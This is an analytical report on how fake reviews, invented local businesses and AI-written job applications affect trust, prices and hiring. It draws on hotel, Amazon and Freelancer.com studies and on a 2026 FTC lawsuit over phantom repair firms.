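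WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) reports a study of "pig butchering", a fraud in which a stranger befriends or courts someone by text, often for months, and then proposes a fake cryptocurrency investment. The researchers compared AI chatbots with people in simulated versions of the long, friendly conversations that precede the pitch. A chatbot passed for human and, by some measures, did better than the people.

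This is closer to the synthetic persona who befriends a household and later mentions a good electrician. Spending that long to win a local repair job used to make little sense. If a human operator costs 20 an hour and needs 40 hours of conversation, winning the job costs 800, but cheating on it gains only 600. A chatbot that holds the same conversations for 10 leaves a profit of 590, and it can befriend the rest of the street at the same time.

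Neither study took place in a neighbourhood group, where readers may know the street on which a persona claims to live. If twelve members live on that street, and each has a 5% chance of noticing that the persona doesn't and saying so, the chance that someone exposes it is 46%. If the forger places ten personas on ten such streets, the chance that at least one is exposed rises above 99%, and the other nine may come under suspicion for having praised the same firm. The 5% is a guess, but the calculation suggests that small groups are better protected against many false neighbours than against one. A group that covers a whole city may have no members from a persona's street who could notice.

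## Sales and rating data on fake reviews

Experiments show how fake praise affects readers, but not which sellers fake it, how long the benefit lasts or what happens to prices. Market data can help answer all three questions, because ratings and prices are public and researchers can often estimate sales. But a good fake review looks like any other, so researchers need a way to count fakes without having to recognise them.

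### Restaurants and hotels

Yelp's software filters out reviews it classifies as suspicious. Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, used filtered restaurant reviews as a proxy for fake ones. According to the summary in He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), *The Market for Fake Reviews*, such reviews are more common for restaurants that are independent, have low ratings or have more close competitors.

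Restaurants with low ratings gain the most from fake reviews. Five fake five-star reviews raise the average of a restaurant with 20 reviews from 3.0 to 3.4 stars, but only from 4.6 to 4.68 if it was already rated highly. This fits Mayzlin's model, in which the worse seller posts more fake reviews. A restaurant with nearby competitors has more reason to fake reviews because diners can easily go next door, and it also has rivals to target with fake negative reviews.

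The method assumes that Yelp's software correctly identifies fake reviews. He and colleagues note that Yelp filtered longer reviews less often. If customers of weak restaurants write shorter reviews, Yelp would filter more of those restaurants' reviews even if none were fake. The method also counts any fake review that gets past the filter as genuine, so an AI agent that writes long, specific reviews could make restaurants look more honest in this kind of data.

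Fake hotel reviews can be studied without relying on a filter by comparing sites with different rules on who can post. In 2011, anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night there through its site in the previous six months. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared the reviews of 2,931 hotels in American cities on the two sites.

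The average hotel had 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia, but the two sites may attract different travellers, so this difference alone doesn't show that reviews were faked. Mayzlin and colleagues therefore asked whether the gap between the sites was wider for hotels whose neighbours had more reason to post fake reviews. Suppose that hotels next to a small independent have 28% bad reviews on TripAdvisor and 16% on Expedia, while isolated hotels have 22% and 15%. The gaps are 12 and 7 points. Different travellers might explain 7 points, but the other 5 appear only where a rival is close by. For a hotel with 120 TripAdvisor reviews, those 5 points equal six extra bad reviews.

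Mayzlin and colleagues estimated from real data that a hotel within half a kilometre of an independent hotel with a small owner had about six more fake bad reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had 30 bad reviews in total. They also estimated that independent hotels with small owners had about seven more fake five-star reviews for themselves than chain hotels with large owners. The average hotel had 37 five-star reviews in total.

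Their explanation is that a fake review helps one hotel, but its exposure hurts every hotel with the same owner, so an owner with a single hotel has less to lose. When an executive at an Irish hotel solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel's page and removed reviews of other hotels in the group.

There is stronger evidence that hotels use fake reviews to attack their neighbours than to praise themselves. Travellers can rarely tell who owns the hotel next door, so it is hard to see why genuine TripAdvisor users would rate a hotel lower because of its neighbour's owner. Controlling for details such as a hotel's age and class left most of the neighbour effects intact but roughly halved the estimates for self-praise. Unobserved differences between hotels might explain some of the self-praise effect that remained. A comparison with Orbitz, another booking site, found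 effects in the same direction, though some were smaller.

Like a small independent hotel, a self-employed electrician keeps all the profit from a fake review and has only one business to lose if someone exposes him. If the hotel results carry over, sole traders have more reason to fake reviews than national repair chains do. But fake reviews are less rewarding in trades where customers come mainly through friends.

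### What a verified transaction costs a forger

The hotel results suggest that requiring a booking deters fake reviews, but they do not rule out fake reviews on Expedia. If fake reviews made up the same share of a hotel's reviews on both sites, they would cancel out in the comparison.

If a site requires a booking before a review, each fake review costs money. A hotelier who books his own room gets the money back, less the site's commission, but to review a competitor he has to pay the competitor's full rate. The requirement should therefore prevent fake negative reviews of competitors better than it prevents hoteliers from praising their own hotels, though the hotel data do not show whether it does.

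Many Amazon sellers pay for reviews, recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups. According to He and colleagues, the reviewer usually buys the product and posts a five-star review, then the seller refunds the cost through PayPal. The review carries Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label because the purchase was real. Of the reviews of these products that Amazon later deleted, 98% had the label, compared with 96% of those it kept.

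A fake review costs the seller the expense of making the product, plus tax, the PayPal fee and Amazon's commission. "The Market for Fake Reviews" compares two products that both sell for $25, with Amazon taking 8%. If the product costs $15 to make, a fake review costs about $19, which the seller recovers after 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the review costs about $24 and takes 8.1 extra sales to recover. At the same price, sellers whose products cost less to make therefore need fewer extra sales to recover the cost of a fake review.

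A fake review of a repair can cost even less, because the seller does not have to give anything away. Suppose a platform handles payment for local jobs and keeps 15%. An electrician asks a friend to book a $200 job, does no work and refunds her. Her verified five-star review costs him only the platform's $30 fee. On the platform that Farronato and colleagues studied, a first review raised the chance of winning a job by 2.8 percentage points per bid. If his average profit on a job is $100, he recovers the $30 after about eleven bids.

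Free AI text hardly changes these sums, since writing the review was never the main expense.

### Amazon sellers who bought reviews

The Amazon data are the strongest market evidence because researchers saw sellers buying reviews rather than inferring it. Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants working for He and colleagues picked about 1,500 products, as randomly as they could, from posts in the Facebook groups where sellers bought reviews. The researchers tracked the products' ratings, prices and sales ranks on Amazon, and also collected reviews of 2,714 competing products.

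Most of the products were neither new nor badly rated when the researchers first saw sellers seeking reviews for them. Half had been on sale for more than five months, and the average rating for the whole group was 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for other products in the same searches. Earlier review campaigns that nobody observed may explain some of the high ratings.

After a fake review campaign began, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled. Those reviews' average rating rose from about 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, then fell back within two to four weeks. Estimated sales rose from around 16 units a week to about 20. But sellers often cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so the reviews may not have caused all of the increase.

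To isolate the effect of fake reviews, He and colleagues used a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers of 74 products happened to start buying fake reviews just before or during the purge, and gained few or no extra reviews. The sales ranks of these products worsened by about 22%, while those of products whose sellers bought reviews at other times improved by about 16%. Sales had been falling before most campaigns, so the decline in the 74 products is roughly what would have happened without fake reviews.

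The unlucky products were older on average and had more reviews, so the researchers matched similar products. The purge also coincided with the start of the pandemic in the United States, when shopping habits changed abruptly. The researchers repeated the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or four weeks later, and found no gap in either case. The later date also fell during the pandemic, so the pandemic alone probably does not explain the result.

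Sales fell when sellers stopped buying fake reviews. Ratings fell below their level around the start of the campaigns, and the share of one-star reviews rose considerably. For products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when the buying began, more than 20% of new reviews were one-star two months after it ended. Products kept their better positions in search results for at least two months, so lower visibility probably didn't cause the drop in sales.

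The fall in ratings bears on the dispute over which sellers forge most. If good sellers bought reviews to get noticed, as some models predict, their ratings should have held up once real customers were writing the reviews. He and colleagues (2022) conclude in the abstract of the published version that mostly low-quality products use forged reviews. However, ratings are an imperfect measure of quality, and some customers may have given one star to correct an average they thought was inflated.

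Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of these products, but half of those deletions came more than 53 days after the review was posted. The median campaign lasted six days, so a seller could finish one and get much of the benefit before losing the reviews.

The later fall in ratings on Amazon depended on customers finding out how good the products were. With credence services, whose quality customers can't easily judge even after buying them, a seller's rating might stay high after he stops buying fake reviews, so a rating that doesn't fall would not show that he was honest.

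### Misinformation, mistrust and prices

Fake reviews can mislead shoppers about the product they describe, and can also make shoppers doubt every rating, including those of honest sellers. Gandhi and colleagues call these effects misinformation and mistrust. To separate them, they combined the Facebook data with a survey and a model of demand.

They first estimated how many reviews each seller had bought. They labelled a reviewer as fake if she had given five stars to several products whose sellers appeared to buy reviews. By this measure, an average of 47% of the five-star reviews were fake for products whose sellers were seen buying reviews, compared with 0.6% of all reviews for honest sellers' products. After removing the fakes, they estimated that 41% of genuine reviewers would have a five-star experience with a typical product whose seller bought reviews, and 64% with an honest seller's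 product.

Fake reviews can close much of this gap. Suppose a product has 100 genuine reviews, 41 of them with five stars. If bought reviews make up 47% of its five-star reviews, the seller has bought about 36. These raise the product's five-star share from 41% to 57% (77 of 136 reviews).

Gandhi and colleagues surveyed 401 people in July 2023 to measure mistrust. Each person looked at ten Amazon product pages and estimated the chance that the seller had bought reviews. The average estimate was 42% for products whose sellers had bought them and 39% for the others. Respondents had a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews were but, much like the readers in the experiments on individual reviews, could not tell which products had them. They were also more suspicious of highly rated products.

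The researchers paid for accuracy, but their payment rule could reward people for misreporting their beliefs. An answer of x% earned x cents if the seller had bought reviews and 100 − x cents if not. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would earn an average of 52 cents by answering 40, but 60 cents by answering 0. The median answers were 40% and 36%, so many people apparently did not exploit this, but the payments are a weaker guarantee of honest answers than they seem.

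Gandhi and colleagues used these beliefs in a model in which shoppers estimate quality from the rating and number of reviews, lower that estimate because some reviews may be fake, and then weigh quality against price. They fitted the model to weekly Amazon sales, ratings and prices. A 1% increase in expected quality raised sales by about 1.5%. The fitted model let them simulate what shoppers would buy and what sellers would charge without fake reviews, without mistrust, or without either.

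The table uses the simulations in their December 2024 draft. Each row gives the change from a market with no forged reviews and fully trusting shoppers, after sellers have adjusted their prices. Welfare is the value shoppers get from their purchases minus what they pay.

| Simulated market | Shoppers' welfare | Review buyers' profits | Honest sellers' profits | Amazon's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
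| Forged reviews, trusting shoppers | −0.79% | +30.2% | −3.2% | +0.7% |
| No forged reviews, mistrustful shoppers | +0.15% | −3.5% | −1.7% | −1.7% |
| Forged reviews, mistrustful shoppers | −0.68% | +27.7% | −4.9% | −1.0% |

Most of the harm comes from misinformation, because forged reviews can put a bad product above a good one. Mistrust makes shoppers think less of all products, and it rarely makes a bad product look better than a good one. Mistrust still causes many mistakes, but they tend to be small, such as choosing a slightly worse product.

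Mistrust alone would lower shoppers' welfare by 0.04% if prices stayed fixed. When sellers can change their prices, shoppers' welfare rises by 0.15%, because sellers with excellent ratings can no longer charge as much of a premium. Shoppers pay less, though they are less sure about the product. This reduces honest sellers' profits, which are lowest when they face both forged reviews and mistrust.

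Later estimates are similar. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports that in the 2025 version, fake reviews raise unit sales by 27.2% for sellers who buy them and reduce honest sellers' unit sales by 4.4%.

These welfare losses are much smaller than the 12% of spending lost in the mock shop that Akesson and colleagues built. The fake reviews in that shop always promoted the worst product. In the Amazon simulations, sellers who buy fake reviews account for only about 16% of units sold, and some of their products are good.

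The last column of the table shows why a platform may police too little. Amazon earns a share of sales, so it loses revenue when shoppers mistrust ratings and gains revenue when forged reviews persuade them to spend more. If Amazon deleted every forged review without telling anyone, shoppers would stay mistrustful, the market would move from the bottom row to the middle one, and Amazon's revenue would fall from 1.0% below the baseline to 1.7% below. If shoppers noticed the clean-up and regained their trust, revenue would return to the baseline. Amazon would earn the most by leaving the forgeries up and convincing shoppers that the reviews are clean.

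Gandhi and colleagues conclude in the summary of their paper's 2025 version that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform. Amazon therefore has a reason to fight them, but also a reason to care more about appearing to fight them than about doing so. The incentive may differ for sites funded by advertising. TripAdvisor, for example, earned 35% of its 2011 revenue from links that sent visitors to Expedia, according to Mayzlin and colleagues. Such a site needs people to keep reading its reviews, but it doesn't necessarily lose money when they choose a cheaper hotel.

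### Whether mistrust would lower local prices

The change in prices depends on what effect the ratings had before people stopped trusting them. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a household would pay 400 for a repair by a good electrician and 200 for one by a bad one, and that half of electricians are good. The work costs any electrician 150, and competitors undercut each other as long as they can make a profit.

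A hypothetical town has one good electrician and one bad one. If a household trusts their ratings, the bad one can offer it a gain of at most 50, by charging 150 for work worth 200. The good one wins the job by charging just under 350. If the household stops trusting ratings, both electricians' work looks worth 300, and competition pushes both prices down to 150. The household then hires the bad electrician half the time, but its expected gain rises from 50 to 150. This is an extreme form of the effect that Gandhi and colleagues found on Amazon.

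Suppose a town has two good electricians, and a household's neighbour recommends one of them. If the household trusts ratings, it knows that both are good, so both charge 150 and it gains 250. If it stops trusting ratings, the electrician without a recommendation seems worth only 300. The recommended one can then charge nearly 250, and the household gains just over 150. The price rises by nearly 100 because ratings had allowed a stranger to compete with the neighbour's electrician.

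The second town may be the more common kind. Most customers in the survey by Farronato and colleagues had found their professional by word of mouth, whereas few shoppers know anyone who can vouch for a humidifier. Mistrust would then favour established tradespeople, and newcomers would take longer to build a reputation. According to the UCLA summary, a large number of reviews is one of the best signs of a credible rating, although shoppers in the survey gave it little attention. If buyers learned to rely on the number of reviews, a new electrician with three honest reviews would be worse off.

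Capacity also limits the offset. An Amazon seller can ship more units by cutting his price, but an electrician who is booked until spring has no reason to cut his. Many customers of local services do choose by price, though, so tradespeople who have time for more work face price competition.

The harm from misinformation could also be larger for local services than the Amazon figures suggest. Gandhi and colleagues measure quality by genuine customers' ratings, so their estimate of welfare loss would not include the cost of an unnecessary fuse board. Nobody has estimated such a model for repairs.

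### How common forged reviews are

Platforms' removal figures don't reliably measure how many reviews are forged. Amazon's deletions rose sharply in March 2020, but the rise reflects Amazon's policy that month more than the number of reviews sellers were forging. A count can rise because of more forgery, better detection or a single clean-up. It also omits forgeries that the platform has missed or not yet reached, and may include honest reviews deleted by mistake.

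The Facebook groups show demand more directly. Between March and October 2020, He and colleagues found about 23 active groups on an average day, each with around 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews per day. That comes to about 13,000 requests a day, though sellers often posted the same request in several groups. The count covers only groups that appeared in a search for Amazon reviews, and no comparable data exist for plumbers or carers.

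Sellers had bought reviews for about 19% of the products in the data used by Gandhi and colleagues. The researchers built their sample around products whose sellers they had already seen buying reviews, so this figure is not an estimate for Amazon as a whole.

None of these figures measures the share of reviews that AI wrote. The hotel data are from 2011, and the purchases on Facebook happened more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Counting AI-written reviews now requires a detector, and where such reviews are rare, false alarms could make up much of the count.

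Platforms' AI-written review summaries may give fake reviews disproportionate influence. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, a working paper using Amazon data, argues that these summaries lean towards the sentiments of fake reviews. If the same is true on sites for local services, people who read only the summary would be the most exposed to this bias.

The most recent figures for local businesses come from an April 2026 survey by Local Impact, which sells software for managing reviews. It surveyed 400 owners and managers of American restaurants, shops, medical practices, home-service companies and other local businesses. Of these, 72% said they had received at least one fake review in the past year, and 25% said six or more. In addition, 79% believed or suspected that someone had targeted them with a coordinated burst of fake negative reviews at some point, and 70% suspected competitors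 of using fake praise.

The survey recorded owners' beliefs, and nobody checked the reviews. Owners have an obvious reason to think that harsh reviews are fake, and the company that ran the survey profits from their concern. But the results, like the hotel data, suggest that local rivals attack each other. Gandhi and colleagues found that attacks on Amazon are much less profitable than self-praise, partly because the attacker has to buy the rival's product. Attackers avoid that expense on sites that let anyone review a local firm.

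The survey also found that some 60% of owners become suspicious when a review contains details that do not match the business, such as a service it does not offer or an employee who does not exist. An AI agent that has read the firm's website can avoid most of these mistakes, so owners may notice a smaller share of fake reviews as fakes improve. An electrician who does 150 jobs a year can still check his records for the customer and the job. A busy café has no such records to check, and neither does a customer who wonders whether the praise for a rival electrician is real.

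## Hiring data from a freelance platform after AI wrote the applications

Tradespeople also write to customers, and a reply that deals with a customer's particular problem suggests that somebody has thought about it. There seem to be no data on local hiring since AI agents began writing such replies. The closest evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short, mostly remote jobs such as coding, and workers around the world answer with a price and a short letter. Two groups of economists obtained the company's records from before and after AI made these letters almost effortless to write.

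The letters are much like an electrician's reply to a new customer's enquiry, because in one of the two datasets over 99.9% of applications went to an employer the worker had never worked for.

### How to score a letter

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) scores the overlap in wording between a cover letter and a job post from 0 to 1, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. One employer wanted a section of a WordPress website to scroll sideways. An AI-written letter that restated the request at length scored 0.541. A hasty letter that ended "Plz chat now bro!" scored 0.339 because it mentioned the scrolling and the demo site. A polite, generic letter with four numbered selling points scored 0.001.

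This score can't distinguish understanding a request from repeating it. *Making Talk Cheap*, by Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, uses a stricter test. A language model gives each letter 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine questions. Five questions, which count double, cover tailoring, such as whether the worker understands the goal and has a plan. The other four cover general quality, such as clear English. A letter that nearly duplicates another by the same worker gets no points for tailoring. In a small check, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

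Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting their bid by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. When the researchers tested tailoring and general quality separately, tailoring was worth about $27 and general quality about $7.

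Workers spent little time on these letters. They applied an average of 1.47 minutes after opening the job post, which is about 50 cents' worth of time at $20 an hour. With about 29 applicants per job, the expected gain from a better letter was also small, so even 50 cents could deter someone who was unlikely to do the job well. The separating condition for a costly signal depends on how its cost compares with the expected gain, so a letter that takes little time can still satisfy it.

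When the same worker spent longer on an application, her letter scored higher, and workers with higher scores were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Controlling for time spent reduced the link between scores and this outcome by about 41%. Employers had apparently been using the letter to judge how much care a worker took.

### When the platform offered to write the letter

On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com added a button that used the job post and the worker's profile to write a cover letter. The company gave no advance notice and offered the button only to members on its Plus plan or higher. Employers could not see who used it. Cui and colleagues analysed 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. Of the workers with access, 64.6% tried the button, and it produced 16.8% of all letters after the launch. Workers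 sent over three quarters of the AI-written letters within a minute of clicking the button.

The researchers measured the effect on tailoring with a difference-in-differences design. They subtracted the change in scores among workers without access from the change among workers with access, which cancels out anything that affected both groups equally. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks earlier, and paying members may have taken it up faster than others. The researchers therefore allowed for a separate jump in scores when GPT-4 came out and assumed that this jump had levelled off within a month.

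Access to the button raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations. The estimates imply that workers with access used it in only about 12% of their applications, so the effect of using it was 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had written the most generic letters gained most. Someone whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained only about half as much as the average worker. The button therefore narrowed the differences in tailoring that employers had been relying on.

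Employers paid less attention to tailoring after the launch. Before it, a letter one standard deviation more tailored was about half a percentage point more likely to get a callback, which on this site means a private chat with the employer. Afterwards, this advantage fell by 52%, to about a quarter of a point. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The decline began in the first month and lasted until the data ended.

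The 52% comes from comparing the whole market before and after the launch. Unlike the estimate of the effect on tailoring, it has no control group, so ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have caused part of the change. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the hiring advantage of a better letter began to shrink after ChatGPT's release and shrank further after the button arrived. Even before the launch, tailoring explained less than 0.03% of the variation in callbacks by Cui and colleagues' measure, partly because employers never read many of the letters.

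Workers who wrote their own letters lost out too. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the platform's AI tool and by 36% for other letters. Some of those other letters may have been written with ChatGPT, but employers could not tell which, so workers who wrote their own would have been hurt as well. An electrician who still writes his own replies could lose out in the same way.

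Experienced employers adjusted more. The link fell by 51% among those who had hired someone on the site in the previous three months, compared with 28.5% among the others. Households rarely hire an electrician, so they probably resemble the inexperienced employers and may keep trusting tailored replies for longer. They would then be like the naive buyers in Knapp's model, whose trust makes exaggeration worthwhile.

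The employers who discounted letters were right to do so. Galdin and Silbert found that in applications from after March 2024, a better-tailored letter no longer predicted a five-star rating. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted one, but employers could not see it. Among letters written with the AI button, those from applications that took longer tended to have lower tailoring scores.

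Even so, Cui and colleagues found that workers who spent 3.2 minutes longer editing the draft the button produced had a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. These workers may have edited more carefully when a job suited them, or employers may have noticed something in the edited letters that neither score measures. Access to the button alone brought no reliable gain in callbacks.

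### From letters to work histories

Employers gave more weight to work histories as letters lost influence. Freelancer.com calculates a reputation score from each worker's past jobs and reviews, and uses it to rank applications. Cui and colleagues found that the link between this score and callbacks became 22% stronger after the launch, but they detected no change in its link with final offers.

Galdin and Silbert's estimates show how this affects newcomers. Each estimate is the price cut that would improve a worker's chances of being hired as much as a one standard deviation improvement in her letter or reputation would.

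| Improvement of one standard deviation | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |

Before ChatGPT, a worker whose reputation was one standard deviation below a rival's could make up for it with a letter one standard deviation better and a price cut of about $2. By 2024, she needed the same advantage in her letter and a price cut of about $31.

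Distrust of letters may not be the only reason. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and employers may read only the top of a longer list, where the platform puts workers with good reputations. The researchers tried to include only applications that employers had probably seen, but they had to infer which ones partly from the reputation score.

Evidence from Upwork, a rival platform, suggests the opposite. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 workers and 2.26 million contracts from 2021 to March 2026. They compared work that AI can do, such as translation, with work it can hardly do, such as music production. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed categories fell by about 7% relative to unexposed ones. They then split this fall among the attributes clients see on a worker's profile. Reputation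 contributed a decline of 2.9%, self-description 2.8%, and education and past employment 2.4%, while price contributed a rise of 1.1%. The changes were larger in the final year.

Siddiq and Zhang suggest that AI has made the work itself more similar across freelancers, so clients care less about who does it. Part of the decline in reputation's contribution follows automatically from the fall in demand. The researchers also saw no application letters and had only one snapshot of most profile details. Still, their result is a reason to doubt that buyers will always turn to work histories. The result matters less for manual trades, because a chatbot does not make a careless electrician's wiring safer.

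The two Freelancer.com papers study the same button on the same platform, so they are not independent of each other. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, tested the idea separately by having job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT. When writers could use it, employers and investors made 4–9% larger errors in judging their expertise. Demand for costlier evidence, such as background investigations, also rose by about 6–9%.

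However, ChatGPT made the judgments about writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurate, because it helped experts more than non-experts. The same effect might benefit skilled plumbers who struggle to write in the local language, as well as their customers.

### A simulated market without informative letters

None of these data reveal whether employers ended up hiring worse workers. To estimate that, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT. A worker who bids b for a job that costs her c to do, and spends e minutes on the application, expects to gain

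P(b − c) − e²/(2k),

where P is her chance of winning the job and k is higher for abler workers, who find it easier to write a good letter. She keeps writing until another minute would cost her more than it adds to her expected profit.

The researchers used this to infer each worker's ability, k, from the time the worker spent. Suppose another minute would add 10 cents to the expected profit of each of two workers. Each stops when e/k equals 0.10. If one stops after a minute and the other after three, their values of k are 10 and 30, so the second is more able under the model.

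In this model, "ability" means finding it easy to write a tailored application. Nobody tested the workers' coding. Workers with higher estimated ability did finish more jobs with five stars, so the measure has some connection with good work. But it may suit coders better than electricians, who can be excellent at wiring but dislike writing.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market with letters that took no effort to write and gave employers no information, so employers had to choose by price, reputation, country and how soon a worker had applied. The table compares the simulation with what happened on the platform after ChatGPT's release.

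| Outcome | Observed change | Simulated change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs filled | −3% | −1.5% |
| Average winning bid | $113 to $108 | $108 to $103 |
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | Not measured | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | Not measured | +14% |
| Workers' total gain from the market | Not measured | −4% |
| Employers' total gain | Not measured | Up by less than 1% |

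The observed falls in pay and hiring are similar to the simulated ones, but this only weakly supports the model because applications per job doubled over the same period and the jobs may have changed. Cui and colleagues found no change in pay, hiring or completed jobs in the five months after the button launched.

In the simulation, more able workers lose out partly because they tend to need higher pay. When employers cannot recognise ability, they choose more by price, which favours cheaper workers. Employers hire weaker workers but pay them less, so they end up about as well off as before, much as lower prices offset the harm from mistrust on Amazon.

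The simulation removes all information from the letters, but in 2024 a better letter was still worth more than half of what it had been. The simulation also gives employers no new ways to check applicants. Real employers might therefore lose fewer good workers than the 19% it estimates.

### Replies from local tradespeople

The evidence applies most directly to tailored replies, because a household's message about its kitchen circuit works much like a job post. An AI agent can answer it on behalf of any electrician, or of someone who is not an electrician.

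The findings apply less directly to a remembered detail, such as the flickering hall light, because almost all of the Freelancer.com letters went to strangers. The data concern attention rather than familiarity. The electrician's own agent can probably mention the light as easily as it can restate a job post, but an outsider's agent would first have to find out about it.

Competition is also much weaker in a local market. Around 0.6% of applications in Cui and colleagues' data led to an offer, while about 7% of bids led to a recorded hire on the home-improvement platform that Farronato and colleagues studied. A household with three quotes can read them all and ring each electrician. It also has less to gain from price competition, since a town's electricians do not compete with cheaper ones abroad.

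The larger difference is that employers on Freelancer.com can check a worker's record. The platform handles the payments and keeps each worker's history, so an employer who distrusts the letter can look at real past jobs. Cui and colleagues warn that the loss could be worse in markets without such records. Many local firms have only reviews on sites with no record of the job, and an AI agent can write those too.

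Galdin and Silbert's simulation gives some idea of how much newcomer dues might rise if households rely on past records. Without informative letters, workers with the best reputations won jobs 2.2% more often, and those with no previous jobs on the site won 6.7% less often. These changes are small, but the simulation assumes that employers valued reputation only as much as they did before ChatGPT. They valued it much more by 2024, so beginners' actual losses may have been larger.

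Buyers may also rely on a seller's apparent background. Without informative letters, simulated employers hired workers from English-speaking countries 4.5% more often and workers from South Asia 2.5% less often. The model does not show whether employers' preferences between countries reflect prejudice or experience. A household choosing an electrician could similarly judge by surname or accent, and a good electrician would no longer have a letter that might change the household's mind.

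Unlike employers on Freelancer.com, local buyers can ask an electrician to look at the fault before they choose whom to hire. The visit takes him about an hour, and he has to answer questions in person, without an agent writing for him. A newcomer can offer this as easily as an established firm, and probably has more free time.

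## Court records of invented local businesses

On 11 May 2026, the United States and the state of Illinois sued a Chicago company that trades as Premium Home Service, alleging that it advertised thousands of local repair firms that did not exist. The case, *United States and Illinois v. B.E.S.T. GDR*, arose from an investigation by the Illinois attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) gives only the plaintiffs' side. The FTC lists the case as pending, so the allegations remain unproven.

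### From a search to a visit

In February 2024, a Google search for a heating contractor in Buffalo Grove, a suburb of Chicago, brought up four firms. One was Levine Heating and Cooling, which had 4.7 stars from 14 reviews and "5+ years in business". Its profile gave an address in Buffalo Grove and a phone number with the 847 area code, which covers the suburbs north and northwest of Chicago. The plaintiffs allege that Premium Home Service made the firm up and that no such business existed at the address. Levine had the fewest reviews of the four firms, but nothing else on the page would have looked odd to a customer.

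The plaintiffs describe what usually happened when people rang the company's numbers, but they do not describe anyone who hired Levine. Staff, mostly outside the United States, answered with the name of the invented firm. They promised a technician, typically within a three-hour window that day, often without knowing whether anyone was free. The visit cost between $49 and $149, with the repair extra, and a year's membership cost about the same as a visit. Staff usually took a new member's card details during the call. The company looked for a local contractor to do the job only after booking the visit.

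Sometimes the company found no one to send. A man in Texas paid "Horton Electrical Service" for a membership because he wanted a socket in his garage, but nobody came. After the company repeatedly refused him a refund, he drove to the firm's address and found a doughnut shop. In Illinois, a contractor did come to repair the thermostat for a customer's floor heating. He worked for ten to fifteen minutes and charged $175 on top of the membership fee. Shortly after he left, the customer found the basement wall hot and smoking, and had to pay another firm hundreds of dollars to fix it.

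FTC commissioner Meador (2026) points out in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* that the alleged fraud caught people who had taken extra trouble to find a reputable local firm. They had looked for a nearby address and read the reviews, both of which the company had allegedly forged.

### How large the scheme was

The plaintiffs allege that the company has deceived well over 100,000 customers since at least 2018 and taken tens of millions of dollars from them. The Department of Justice puts the number of fake profiles on Google Search and Maps at over 15,000. The complaint mentions only "thousands" of profiles, along with more than 7,600 phone numbers in over 250 area codes.

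KARE 11's *Phantom Fixers*, a Minnesota television investigation that predates the lawsuits, used leaked company data to count over 7,000 listings and nearly 16,000 phone numbers. These figures are almost the reverse of the official ones. Somebody may have confused listings with phone numbers, or the counts may cover different periods. The same data put the company's income at more than $79 million between 2018 and 2023.

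Minnesota's attorney general has brought a parallel suit in state court. According to the *Complaint*, the company posed as hundreds of Minnesota firms, with over 950 local phone numbers, and took millions of dollars from thousands of residents between June 2020 and May 2023. One customer said she would not have hired the company if she had known it wasn't local, because she wants to keep her money in the local economy. KARE 11's data show at least 10,000 customers and $6 million in the state, or roughly $600 each. That is several times the fee for a visit, so much of the income probably came from repair charges.

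KARE 11 also found a method that neither complaint mentions. Someone had changed the phone number on the Google listing of Arney Plumbing, a real 14-year-old firm, and left its photographs and genuine five-star reviews in place. Whoever did this didn't need to forge reviews or earn trust as a newcomer. The reporters traced card payments to Premium Home Service from people who had called the new number. The plumber's billable hours fell from 60 a week to an average of four for nearly two months, and he eventually closed the business.

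A Minnesota roofing firm had already taken the company to court after getting complaints in 2021 from people who were not its customers. The company's lawyer told the judge that his clients were doing "absolutely nothing illegal" and were simply good at ranking high on Google. The judge ordered the company to stop impersonating the roofer, but it could continue to operate under its thousands of other names.

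### How investigators recognised the reviews

According to the plaintiffs, the owner, his relatives, employees and outside firms posted reviews under invented names. Two reviews praising "Adani Electrical Services" in Illinois carried the faces of a professor in North Carolina and a former executive in Virginia, and neither reviewer's name was in the company's customer database. The plaintiffs also say the defendants admit knowing that some of the reviews created by third parties did not come from customers.

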